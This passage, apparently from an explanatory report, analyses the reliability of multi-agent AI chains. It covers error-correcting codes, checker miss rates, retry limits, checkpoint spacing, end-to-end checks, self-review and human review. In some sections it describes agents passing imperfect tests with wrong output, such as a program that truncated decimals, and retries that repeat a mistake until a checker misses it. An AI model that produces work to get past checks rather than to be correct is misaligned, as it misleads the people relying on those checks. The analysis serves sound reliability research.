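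The format mattered much more with a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters. After six hops, fact survival ranged from 81.7% for precise prose to 61.2% for the lists of relations. With JSON, the model lost 20% of the facts when it converted the brief, but fewer than five more points over the next five hops. With precise prose, it lost 4% at the first hop and another 14.5 points over the next five. JSON's fixed headings may have limited the later losses by giving each fact a definite place, although the model may just have been more familiar with JSON.

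To test whether any format helped repair errors, Zeng replaced the task owner's name with another plausible name after the third hop. The weak model then continued each chain twice, once with the right name and once with the wrong one. The wrong name survived through the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name (86% to 100%). JSON kept the wrong name in 97% of chains, so its stability preserved the error as well as correct facts. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts.

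Zeng points out that no agent could have corrected this error from the message alone, because nothing else in the brief implied the owner's name. The experiment therefore shows that structure by itself adds no redundancy, but not whether agents would use redundancy if they had it. A follow-up could give the owner's name and employee number along with a staff list, then corrupt the name or the number and measure how often the next agent notices.

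The strong model's high scores also apply only to copying, since Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete brief. Zeng suggests that the collapses in other relay experiments require either a weak model or a step that transforms the content.

### Many small checks

A single total covers the whole ledger, so it can fill in only one missing amount. Low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s, use many small checks that overlap. In the (3,6) version, each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits. If a check has exactly one missing bit, the decoder fills it in, which may leave another check with only one missing bit. The decoder repeats this until every bit is known or no check has exactly one missing bit.

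Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik use the mathematics of these codes to model teams of agents. For the codes themselves, a short formula predicts how far the decoder gets. Let ε be the share of bits that the channel erases, and let *x*ₙ be the chance that a bit still has no value to report to one of its checks after *n* rounds. A check can supply a bit only if its other five bits are known, which has probability (1 − *x*ₙ)⁵. A bit still has nothing to report if the channel erased it and neither of its other two checks could supply it, so

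*x*ₙ₊₁ = ε[1 − (1 − *x*ₙ)⁵]².

Starting from *x*₀ = ε, the formula gives very different results for erasure rates of 40% and 45%:

| Rounds | 40% erased | 45% erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 10 | 15% | 36% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 36% |

A long enough code recovers almost everything at erasure rates below the threshold of about 42.94%. Above that, the decoder gets stuck, and at 45% about a third of the bits stay missing. Half the transmitted bits are redundant. Sending every bit twice adds the same share of redundancy but would lose 16% of the bits at an erasure rate of 40%. No code with this much redundancy can recover from an erasure rate above 50%.

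In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's model, the bits become small claims, such as "this proof step is valid" or "this function passes its test". Some agents judge single claims and may abstain, while others check groups of claims and may time out. The big change is that real checkers don't compute parity. A test suite computes a logical AND, so a pass shows that every part is right. A failure shows only that at least one part is wrong, and it identifies the wrong part only if all the others are known to be right.

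They illustrate this with a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 incorrectly rewrites 2*k* + 2*j* as 2(*k* + *j* + 1). The agents that judge steps 1 and 2 approve them, while those for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A joint check of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is accepted as valid. A joint check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, step 3 must be wrong.

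Suppose the agent for step 2 also abstains. The failed check then covers two unknown steps, and no other working check covers either of them, so the team can't tell which one is wrong. Coding theorists call such a group a stopping set, because the decoder stops there however many rounds it runs. The ten-by-ten grid of amounts has stopping sets too. If four amounts at the corners of a rectangle are missing, every affected row and column has two gaps, so the team can't work out any of the four from the totals.

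Well-chosen extra checks can break up a stopping set. A joint check of steps 1 and 2 would pass, showing that step 2 is correct, so the error behind the failed check must be in step 3. Checking step 3 alone would show that it is wrong but not whether step 2 is also wrong, because one wrong step is enough to explain the failure.

AND checks also remove the sharp threshold. Suppose each test covers six parts of a program, each part belongs to three tests, and 90% of the parts are right. A test can settle an unjudged part only when the other five parts are right, which happens 59% of the time. All three tests therefore fail to settle it about 7% of the time, even if every test runs perfectly. With parity checks below the threshold, that share would shrink to zero. For a network of agents, smaller tests and more accurate initial parts can therefore matter more than further rounds of discussion.

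Lost messages do more harm than checks that give no verdict, because each check depends on several messages. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik calculated that, in a (3,6) network where 40% of the first judgments are missing, 15% of the claims stay unresolved if a tenth of the checks give no verdict, but 33% do if a tenth of the messages are lost. Checks that overlap in tight loops also leave more claims unresolved than the formula predicts, up to 4.7 times as many in their simulations.

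All these results assume every verdict an agent gives is correct. A test that wrongly passes would certify all six parts at once, and the team would use those verdicts to judge other parts. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik avoid this problem by defining a correct claim as one that meets the checker's own standard, and they acknowledge that code can pass all its tests and still be wrong. They advise auditing a sample of verdicts first and applying the theory only if a negligible share are wrong. They also assume failures are independent. The strongest models in DELEGATE-52 would be poor candidates for this approach without a reliable checker, because most of their losses were silent errors.

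An engineer designing a communication code chooses the parity checks and makes the message satisfy them, but the designer of an agent chain has to find relationships that the task already contains. A ledger contains many more of these relationships than a marketing plan does.

### Is a compiler a noiseless channel?

Programs contain more of these relationships than most documents, and a compiler, which translates a program into a form a computer can run, checks many of them. *Your Compiler Is Shannon's Noiseless Channel*, a follow-up to the blog post *Eichhorst's Principle*, argues that error correction requires sender and receiver to agree on a method over a separate, noiseless channel. It treats the compiler as that channel in agentic coding because the compiler's results are deterministic and need no interpretation.

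A compiler is valuable because it gives the same result for the same program every time, which a model acting as a reviewer may not. But comparing it to a noiseless channel misapplies Shannon's theory. Shannon's encoder and decoder share a code beforehand, but they don't need a noiseless channel to carry the message, and if they had one there would be no errors to correct. Here, a noiseless channel would deliver the customer's intentions to the agent intact, and the compiler has no information about those intentions.

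A compiler is more like a set of parity checks, since it tests whether a program obeys rules that all valid programs obey. But valid programs form a weak code because they can be very similar to each other. A program that adds an expense to a total and one that subtracts it may differ by a single character, and both compile. No validity check can guarantee to detect an error that turns one valid program into another. Compilers catch most random typing errors because random changes usually produce nonsense. Models learn from programs that mostly compile, so their mistakes are probably more likely to compile than random typing errors are.

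The same post ranks three kinds of correction by how much effort they take, and the ranking fits the difference between detecting, locating and correcting errors quite well. A formatter fixes spacing and similar faults. A compiler usually reports the line where a rule was broken and leaves the repair to the agent. A failing test may show only that the program gives the wrong result, so the agent must also find the cause. The advice to let software fix whatever it can before involving a model is sound regardless of the theory.

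*The Correction Radius* extends the analogy, claiming that a feedback loop, like a code, can correct errors only up to a certain distance. It places a missing semicolon close to correct code, a wrong algorithm far away, and a mistaken architecture out of reach. Agents do get stuck in this way, but the post measures distance by how hard a mistake is to fix, while a code's distance is the number of symbols that differ. A missing semicolon and a plus sign in place of a minus are each one character from the right program, but the compiler catches only the missing semicolon. Likewise, the loop cannot detect a mistaken architecture that passes every check, whatever its distance from the right one.

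A third post, *Choose Your Language, Choose Your Channel Capacity*, recommends strict languages such as Go and Java because each rule gives the compiler another way to catch a mistake. This is plausible, but the post reports no measurements. It also ranks Python among the weakest languages for error correction, although Python was the domain where models did best in DELEGATE-52, without any compiler or tests. How often a model errs and how many of its errors a compiler catches are separate quantities, and a company choosing a language would need to know both.

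### Types, schemas, tests and targeted edits

A type is a label that limits what a program can do with a value. If the ledger program gives dollars and euros different types, the compiler will reject a line that adds them together. The programmer has in effect stated the currency twice, once in the label and once in the calculation, and the compiler checks that the two agree. A schema similarly restricts data, for example by requiring every category to be one of eight approved names. It would reject "OS", but it would accept "operating systems" if that name is on the list, even if the purchase was office supplies, and any reasonable schema would accept the $1,520.

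Tests can add information about what the customer wanted. A test that expects $100 to become €85 states the exchange rate a second time, so it would expose a program that used 0.58. Exposing a program that handles refunds incorrectly would require a separate test for refunds. The rate in the test also has to be obtained independently of the rate in the program. If an agent misreads the rate as 0.58 and uses it to write both, the program will pass the test.

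Redundancy in a targeted edit can protect text that nobody meant to change. To change one line in a file, an agent can give the line's number or quote the line. The quotation is redundant because the file already contains those words, so software can refuse the edit if the quotation doesn't match the file. A line number has no such protection, since a wrong number usually still refers to some line.

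*Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared these methods on 640 edits to 224 real Python files. When the file had shifted by a single line since the agent read it, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the old text silently went wrong about 2% of the time. Replacing a whole function by name hit the wrong function in 12.7% of cases, even in unchanged files, because several functions shared a name.

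The quotation has to be long enough to identify one place in the file. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes a format that adds lines from above and below the edit until the quoted passage occurs only once. A version that always included at least three surrounding lines used more tokens but made edits more accurate. This is the usual tradeoff in error-correcting codes, where extra symbols reduce the chance of mistaking one message for another.

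*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that models also often misquote the old text, with slightly different spacing or indentation, because they reconstruct it from memory. Software can accept near matches to avoid rejecting good edits, but *Look Before You Leap* found this risky when one edit changes several places. The quoted passages are shorter in such edits, and the rate of silent errors rose to 39%.

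Hashes can also be used to check that a file has not changed between reading and editing. The tools in *Orchestral AI* (2026) keep a hash of each file an agent has read. If the file has changed since then, the agent gets a warning and has to read it again. The agent in the terminal study also refuses to edit a file that has changed since it was read, which prevents one agent from overwriting another's work.

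These methods turn many silent errors into refusals, which are much easier to handle. But they catch errors only in the old text, because the new text has no earlier copy to compare with. An agent told to correct a supplier's name can quote the old line perfectly, replace it in the right place, leave the other 99 entries untouched, and still type $1,520 where the line had $1,250.

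## Where should checks go, and how much can an imperfect checker guarantee?

If a checker notices the $1,520, software can discard the damaged file and have the agent repeat the step, without working out the right amount from the file. Computer networks treat damaged messages the same way. The sender attaches a few check bits, the receiver tests each message against them, and the sender retransmits any message that fails. Detecting an error takes less redundancy than correcting it, so this method often has the least overhead when errors are rare.

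The checker in an agent chain can be a test, a program, a model or a person. Its miss rate *m* is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false alarm rate *f* is the share of good outputs it rejects. If an attempt goes wrong with probability *e*, the checker accepts a bad output with probability *em* and a good one with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The share of accepted outputs that are bad is therefore

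*em* / [*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the checker misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs, the error rate among accepted outputs is 0.01/0.865, or about 1.2%. The chance that all 20 steps in a chain succeed rises from 36% to 79%. Each step takes an average of 1.16 attempts, and each attempt needs a check.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and extends it to several independent checks that must all accept. Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is bad by *m*/(1 − *f*), which is 2/9 in the example. Two checks reduce the share of accepted outputs that are bad to 0.26% and raise 20-step success to 95%. If the factor is above 1, the checker is more likely to accept a bad output than a good one, and the chain would do better without it.

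Extra checks also reject more good work. With six such checks per attempt, a 10,000-step chain would succeed 94% of the time. But a good output would fail at least one check 47% of the time, so each step would take about two attempts.

Zhao and colleagues constructed a family of tasks in which later steps never reveal an earlier mistake. On these tasks, any method that only samples answers at each step, including voting, needs a number of calls per step that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the chain's length. By contrast, an agent that has a perfect checker and retries until it succeeds needs 1/(1 − *e*) attempts per step on average, however long the chain is.

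The formula for accepted errors gives an upper limit on the share of bad outputs even when attempts aren't independent, as long as *e*, *m* and *f* are upper limits that hold on every attempt, whatever happened before. But an agent that has just failed at a step is often more likely to fail at it again.

### When retries repeat the mistake

Suppose the 5% error rate is an average over two kinds of steps. On 95% of steps the agent is always right, and on the other 5% it is always wrong. The checker has the same miss and false alarm rates as before and judges each attempt afresh. The result depends on how many attempts the software allows:

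| Attempts allowed | Steps that end with a bad output | Steps that end with no accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| No limit | 5.0% | 0% |

Without a limit on retries, the agent repeats each hard step until the checker misses the error, and 20-step success drops back to 36%. A limit turns some of these silent errors into erasures. After three rejections in a row, there is a 96% chance that the agent can't do the step, so the software should stop and pass it to another model or a person.

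A limit can also save money. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers, with a fixed budget for a whole set of problems. At some budgets, a method that kept trying each problem until an answer passed solved more problems with such a checker than with a perfect one, because wrong acceptances made it stop sooner on the hardest problems.

A checker that shares the agent's blind spots misses many of the errors the agent makes. If it accepts 80% of them instead of 20%, and the agent's errors are otherwise independent, 4.5% of accepted outputs are bad and 20-step success is only 40%. A second checker doesn't help if it misses the same errors as the first. If both miss the same 20% of bad outputs but raise false alarms independently, requiring both to accept would raise the bad share of accepted outputs from 1.16% to 1.28%, because the second checker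 would remove only good outputs.

The errors of real model judges overlap to a similar degree on some tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzed eight judges' verdicts on answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of final answers that were right barely changed.

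On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The number of judges worth using therefore depends on the task, and one can find it only by testing the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, show why overlap sets a floor. If *R* reviewers each miss a fraction *m* of errors, and a fraction ρ of their judgments are effectively shared, the combined miss rate is about

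*m*ρ + *m*ᴿ(1 − ρ).

Three independent reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 0.8%, but they would miss 10.4% if half their judgments were shared. In Yang and colleagues' system for writing short programs, going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

### Trying until something passes

Repeated sampling became popular partly because it seemed to let weak models match strong ones. A weak model can generate programs until one passes the tests, and if it writes a correct program, the tests should identify it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this stops working when the tests accept some wrong programs. They had models write solutions to short coding problems, used the problems' original tests as the checker, and ran the accepted programs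 through a much larger set of tests.

Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The error went unnoticed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The accepted-error formula explains the ceiling because, with unlimited attempts at one task, the final answer is right as often as an accepted answer is. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, an agent that is right 95% of the time reaches 98.8%. An agent that is right half the time reaches 82%, and one that is right 5% of the time reaches 19%.

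This also explains why Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong acceptances became more common as the number of attempts rose. The easy problems passed within a few attempts, leaving the ones on which most accepted answers were wrong. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When errors were harmful enough, it was best to make no attempts. The models are old, but the ceiling applies to any agent that sometimes errs and any checker that sometimes misses an error.

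Iyengar's paper extends this work with newer data and a planning method. Wrong programs passed the tests more often when they came from stronger models. With one set of tests, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Programs that passed were still more often wrong when they came from weaker models. But if a company upgrades its agent and keeps its old tests, those tests may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

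Checking can even lower success if the agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar looked at a model that judged proposed repairs to real software. Without it, a random attempt fixed the problem 32.5% of the time. Rejecting every repair that the judge thought more likely wrong than right lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge discarded good repairs and nothing replaced them. With four or more attempts to choose from, a strict judge was worth having. (A rejected repair may still be better than a bad one that goes unnoticed, which this measure of success doesn't count.)

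Better checkers can raise the limit on accuracy, but not reliably across tasks. Weaver, a 2025 method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines many weak checkers into one score. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when the model judges chose the answer. On GPQA, Weaver's top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than with a single call to one judge.

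### How far apart should checks be?

A chain can check its file every *L* steps instead of after every step. If the file passes, the chain saves it as a checkpoint, and if it fails, the chain goes back to the last checkpoint. Checking more often adds checking work but reduces the work repeated after an error.

Suppose the checker is perfect, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and a check costs as much as *v* steps. A segment of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability *q*ᴸ, so it takes 1/*q*ᴸ attempts on average, and each attempt costs *L* + *v*. The cost per completed step is

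(*L* + *v*) / (*L* × *q*ᴸ).

For *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1, checking every four steps gives the lowest cost, about 1.5 per step. Checking every step costs 2.1 per step, and checking every 20 steps costs 2.9. The next table gives the best number of steps between checks for other cases, with the cost per step in parentheses.

| Error rate per step | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 4 steps | Check costs 16 steps |
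|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 (1.53) | 7 (2.25) | 11 (4.32) |
| 1% | 9 or 10 (1.22) | 18 (1.46) | 33 (2.07) |
| 0.1% | 31 (1.06) | 61 (1.13) | 119 (1.28) |

When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best number of steps between checks, *L*, is close to √(*v*/*e*), where *v* is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and *e* is the error rate per step. Checking adds about *v*/*L* to the work per step and repeated work adds about *Le*, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal. An agent that errs a hundredth as often can therefore take about ten times as many steps between checks.

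Computer engineers have used a similar rule since 1974, when John Young worked out how often a long computation should save its state in case the machine crashes. John Daly refined the result in 2006. The Young–Daly formula gives the best interval between saves as √(2*CM*), where *C* is the time it takes to save and *M* is the average time between crashes. The factor of 2 appears because a crash is detected immediately, so on average the machine loses only half an interval of work. A silent error isn't detected until the next check, so the whole interval is lost and the factor disappears.

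Silent errors are a problem in supercomputing too, where a flipped bit can corrupt a calculation without stopping it. If a machine saved its state without checking it, the checkpoint could contain the error, and restoring the checkpoint would bring the error back. The usual remedy is to check the state immediately before saving it. Similarly, saving every version of an agent chain's ledger isn't enough unless there is a way to tell which versions are good.

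Zhao and colleagues tested the spacing formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. With a check every four steps, and each check taking as much work as one step, the formula predicted total work equal to 24.4 steps, and the measured total was 24.2. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the spacing that required the least total work, among those tested, was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted.

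This is a favorable test, because the checker was a program that could compute the right answer for a whole segment at once. Most agent chains have no such program. When the model checked a step, each check used 87% as many tokens as doing the step. The model's errors were also concentrated on certain steps, so the assumption that all steps are equally likely to fail was wrong, even though it predicted the average amount of work well.

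Zhao and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't assume errors are independent. If the error rate at every step stays between 3% and 7% regardless of what happened earlier, including failed attempts at the same segment, then checking every four steps with a perfect checker takes between 1.41 and 1.67 units of work per step. This guarantee also fails if the agent always gets a particular step wrong.

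### Uneven steps

Even spacing is best when all steps use the same resources and carry the same risk. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds that it is also best for identifying which step caused a fault. In a simulated chain of 20 equally noisy steps, checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 reduced the worst-case error in identifying the faulty step by 40% to 47% compared with checks placed early, late or at random.

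In real chains, one step may take most of the time. *RippleCP* (2026) measured how much time coding agents saved by restoring a checkpoint after a failure. On average, the first step took 74% of the time before the failure. A checkpoint after that step protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds. A further checkpoint protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved nothing. The experiment covered only 12 runs, but it suggests placing checkpoints after slow steps instead of at fixed intervals.

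Checks also make sense before a step that uses many tokens. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) turns business problems into mathematical models and then into code, and it checks the model before writing the code. The checks used far fewer tokens than the modeling and coding did, and catching mistakes early reduced total token use.

Early checks have another advantage if agents rarely recover from a mistake. In Mittal's experiments, the first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, so an unchecked agent spent most of the run building on a mistake. In 21% of the runs, the agent produced at least one reply that software couldn't read as a valid action, which is a kind of error software can detect with very little computation.

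### A check at the end

The spacing formula assumes a perfect checker. With an imperfect one, spacing also affects how many errors get through. These figures are for a 20-step chain with the original example's 5% error rate, 20% miss rate and 10% false alarm rate, and a check that costs one step:

| Timing of checks | All-steps success | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1.00 |
| After every step | 79% | 2.31 |
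| After every 4 steps | 78% | 1.62 |
| Only at the end | 72% | 2.33 |
| After every 4 steps and again at the end | 94% | 2.24 |

Checking every four steps is almost as reliable as checking every step and costs 30% less. This assumes the checker is as accurate on four steps of work as on one, which may be optimistic for a model that has to read a long list of changes.

The last row also assumes that the final check catches 80% of the errors the earlier checks missed. That is unlikely if it repeats the same comparison, but more plausible if it compares the finished ledger with the original, while the earlier checks compared each file with the one before.

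*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why such a check matters. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk, the memory, the software or the network can each damage the file, and making any one of them more reliable doesn't establish that the copy is right. The receiving computer has to compare what it stored with the original. Checks along the way can't replace this final comparison, but they are still useful because a damaged file takes less work to repair if the network detects the damage early.

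"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes a failure at MIT. A network there checked each packet of data as it crossed each link, so programmers assumed that their transfers were reliable. But one of the computers that joined the links sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. Over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

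An agent chain can fail in the same way. If an agent writes $1,520 at step 7, and the check at step 8 only compares the new file with step 7's, every later check will pass. Comparing the finished ledger with the original would expose the error. The equivalent for Anthropic's application builder is to compare the finished program with what the customer wanted, because a program could pass every test written from a mistaken specification.

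When the final checker is imperfect, the end-to-end argument needs a qualification, because earlier checks improve the result as well as saving work. They leave fewer errors for the final checker to miss. For example, a final check with a 20% miss rate leaves 28% of accepted results bad if the chain had no earlier checks, but only 6% if it had one every four steps.

### What happened when agents checked one another

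Checks between agents have produced mixed results in practice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs across six benchmarks and up to nine models, for 260 combinations in all. One design was a single agent. In another, several agents worked independently and software simply joined their answers together. In the centralized design, a coordinating agent divided up the task, cross-checked the other agents' answers and combined them. All the designs had the same budget of tokens. The table shows average success rates for one agent and for central coordination:

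| Tasks | One agent | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About the same |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Across the six benchmarks, central coordination scored about 44% on average, while a single agent scored 45.5%. Central coordination averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The large gain in financial analysis came mostly from dividing up the work, since independent agents with no cross-checking already beat the single agent by 57%. In the planning game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and finish. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used its limited tokens on messages.

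Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and centrally coordinated ones only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates. The single agent already failed more than half the tasks, so that ratio had to be below 2, and it was about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the designs, their amplification figure had no significant relationship with success.

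*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a theorem that rules out the first as a ratio of failure rates. The theorem states that if one worker's mistake is enough to spoil the result, *n* unchecked workers fail at most *n* times as often as one. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used teams of up to four, so by this bound those teams could fail at most four times as often as a single worker.

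The count of factual errors is better evidence for checking. Designs in which agents checked each other's work had 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the answers are mostly numbers. Independent agents had 4.6% more. But the designs also differed in how they divided the work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. It does show that a team can make fewer factual errors without completing more tasks, if checking uses up the budget for doing them.

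### When a model reviews its own work

Self-review is the easiest kind of model check to set up, but it is also the most likely to share the agent's blind spots. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra solve chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. When the same model checked each step in a separate call, all 70 chains were correct throughout, compared with 64 when it solved the whole chain in a single call and 65 when it worked step by step with the full history repeated each time. The checked version also used a much shorter prompt than the full-history version, so the check may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a model can evidently check its own work usefully when each step has a definite answer and the review starts fresh.

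Self-review is riskier if the reviewer rewrites the output instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose it fixes a fraction *r* of bad outputs and spoils a fraction *s* of good ones. Review helps only if

*er* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

For an agent with a 5% error rate, a reviewer that fixes half the errors adds more errors than it removes if it spoils more than 2.6% of good outputs. That limit falls as the agent's error rate falls, and is 0.5% for an agent with a 1% error rate.

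This is probably one reason early experiments with self-correction were disappointing. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less accurate on school mathematics problems when it reviewed its answers without outside feedback. In Omidvar and Akhlaghi's tests, repeated criticism also made small models' answers worse unless the software kept the best version so far. Keeping the earlier output unless a test confirms that the new one is better avoids most of this danger.

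Having outside information matters more than who does the review. An agent can compare its work with something else if it runs the program, reopens the original ledger or adds up the column again. If it only rereads its own output, it can still catch slips, but it will probably repeat a misreading, such as taking "OS" to mean "operating systems".

### Where people should look

People are usually the most expensive checkers, so the spacing formula suggests using them rarely. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a timing model for people who supervise an agent. In a preliminary study, eight people worked with commercial agents that asked for approval only at the end. Seven were dissatisfied with this, but checking every step was no better. One participant said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself."

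In the preliminary study, people typically noticed that the result was wrong, read through the history from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. Zhou and colleagues' model chooses approval points that minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 participants, approval at these points took 13.54% less time than approval at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The saving is fairly small, perhaps because each interruption also takes time.

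A person reviewing work that has already passed several checks will rarely find an error. In the original example, about one accepted step in 86 is bad, and reviewers who find so few errors may stop reading closely. It would be better to send reviewers the steps where the agent ran out of attempts or two checkers disagreed. With a limit of two attempts in the earlier example, a person would see about 4% of the steps, and most of those would contain a real error.

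*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system for cases where experts have little time. One part breaks a solution into pieces and proposes as many possible errors as it can, which lowers the miss rate. Another part tests each proposed error, which lowers the false alarm rate.

People also have information that no checker inside the chain can get. The customer who asked in one sentence for a game-making program knows whether it should include music, which neither the compiler nor the evaluator agent can determine. She could read the planner's list of 16 features before the generator writes any code and cross out the ones she doesn't want.

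## Can the numbers a bound depends on be measured well enough?

In the 20-step example, checking every step raises the chance that every step succeeds from 36% to 79%, but this assumes that the checker misses 20% of errors. A company would have to measure that rate. If it tested the checker on 100 known errors and the checker missed 20, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 13% to 29%. The chance that all 20 steps succeed would then be between 71% and 86%. For a chain of 200 steps, the range would be 3% to 22%.

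Every guarantee about voting, noisy gates or retries depends on the error rate, the shared-error rate and the miss rate staying below certain values. Someone still has to show that this holds in a particular workflow.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that language models, being statistical, can't support the hard assurances safety engineering needs. This seems too strong as a general claim, because von Neumann derived firm guarantees for machines whose parts fail at random. But he could assume a failure rate, which a company running an agent workflow has to measure.

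### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails with probability *p*, it completes *N* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, gives limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models, where ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 clean trials.

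For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, the error rate per step can be at most about 5 in 100 million. Showing this by direct testing takes about 58 million error-free trials. For a 20-step chain, the error rate can be as high as 0.26%, and about 1,170 error-free trials are enough. In both cases the test has to cover about 58 times as many steps as the chain, so running the whole chain 59 times and checking for failures takes about the same amount of testing. If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to 93.

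An agent also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on the chain has only a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. At a true success rate of 99.9%, the chance is 94%.

The rule assumes that trials are independent. If a company tests ten steps on each of 100 ledgers, and errors depend mostly on the ledger, its 1,000 error-free trials may be little better evidence than 100 independent ones. The upper limit on the error rate would then be nearer 3% than 0.3%. The trials also have to resemble the real work, because an agent that makes no errors on tidy ledgers may still make them on ledgers full of abbreviations. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each kind of case should come up in testing as often as it does in use.

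### MAKER's calibration

A test for independent errors can look reasonable and still rule out very little. Meyerson and colleagues ran one for MAKER, a system that voted on each move of a million-move puzzle. Before the full run, they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times, and they took this as a sign that the errors were independent enough for voting.

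By the rule of three, that result still allows both answers to be wrong on as many as 3 steps in 10,000, or about 315 steps of the full puzzle. (This calculation uses the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper.) If the two answers' errors were fully independent, at a rate of about one in 1,000 each, both answers would be wrong on only about one step in a million, and the test could not distinguish that rate from 3 in 10,000.

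The forecast depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If they are, the voting formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer every time on one step in 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such steps and the system would practically never finish. A sample of 10,000 steps would miss all of them 90% of the time. It would also have only a 1% chance of including step 10,241, which later needed 18 votes. The full run did reveal shared errors, and MAKER's rules for discarding replies removed only some of them.

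The completed run is therefore stronger evidence than the forecast. It contains more than a million voted decisions without an error, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3 errors per million decisions. If the true rate were that high, the first run would have been lucky, and a second run of the same length would have only a 5% chance of success. But the run also visited every step of the puzzle, so there is no step on which voting always fails. A repeat of the same puzzle therefore probably has a much higher chance of success than 5%, although the same can't be said of a different task.

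Meyerson and colleagues could also calibrate cheaply because they knew the right answer to every step in advance. Most companies don't.

### The limits of testing, and two replies

Aircraft engineers have also faced this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a test of 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

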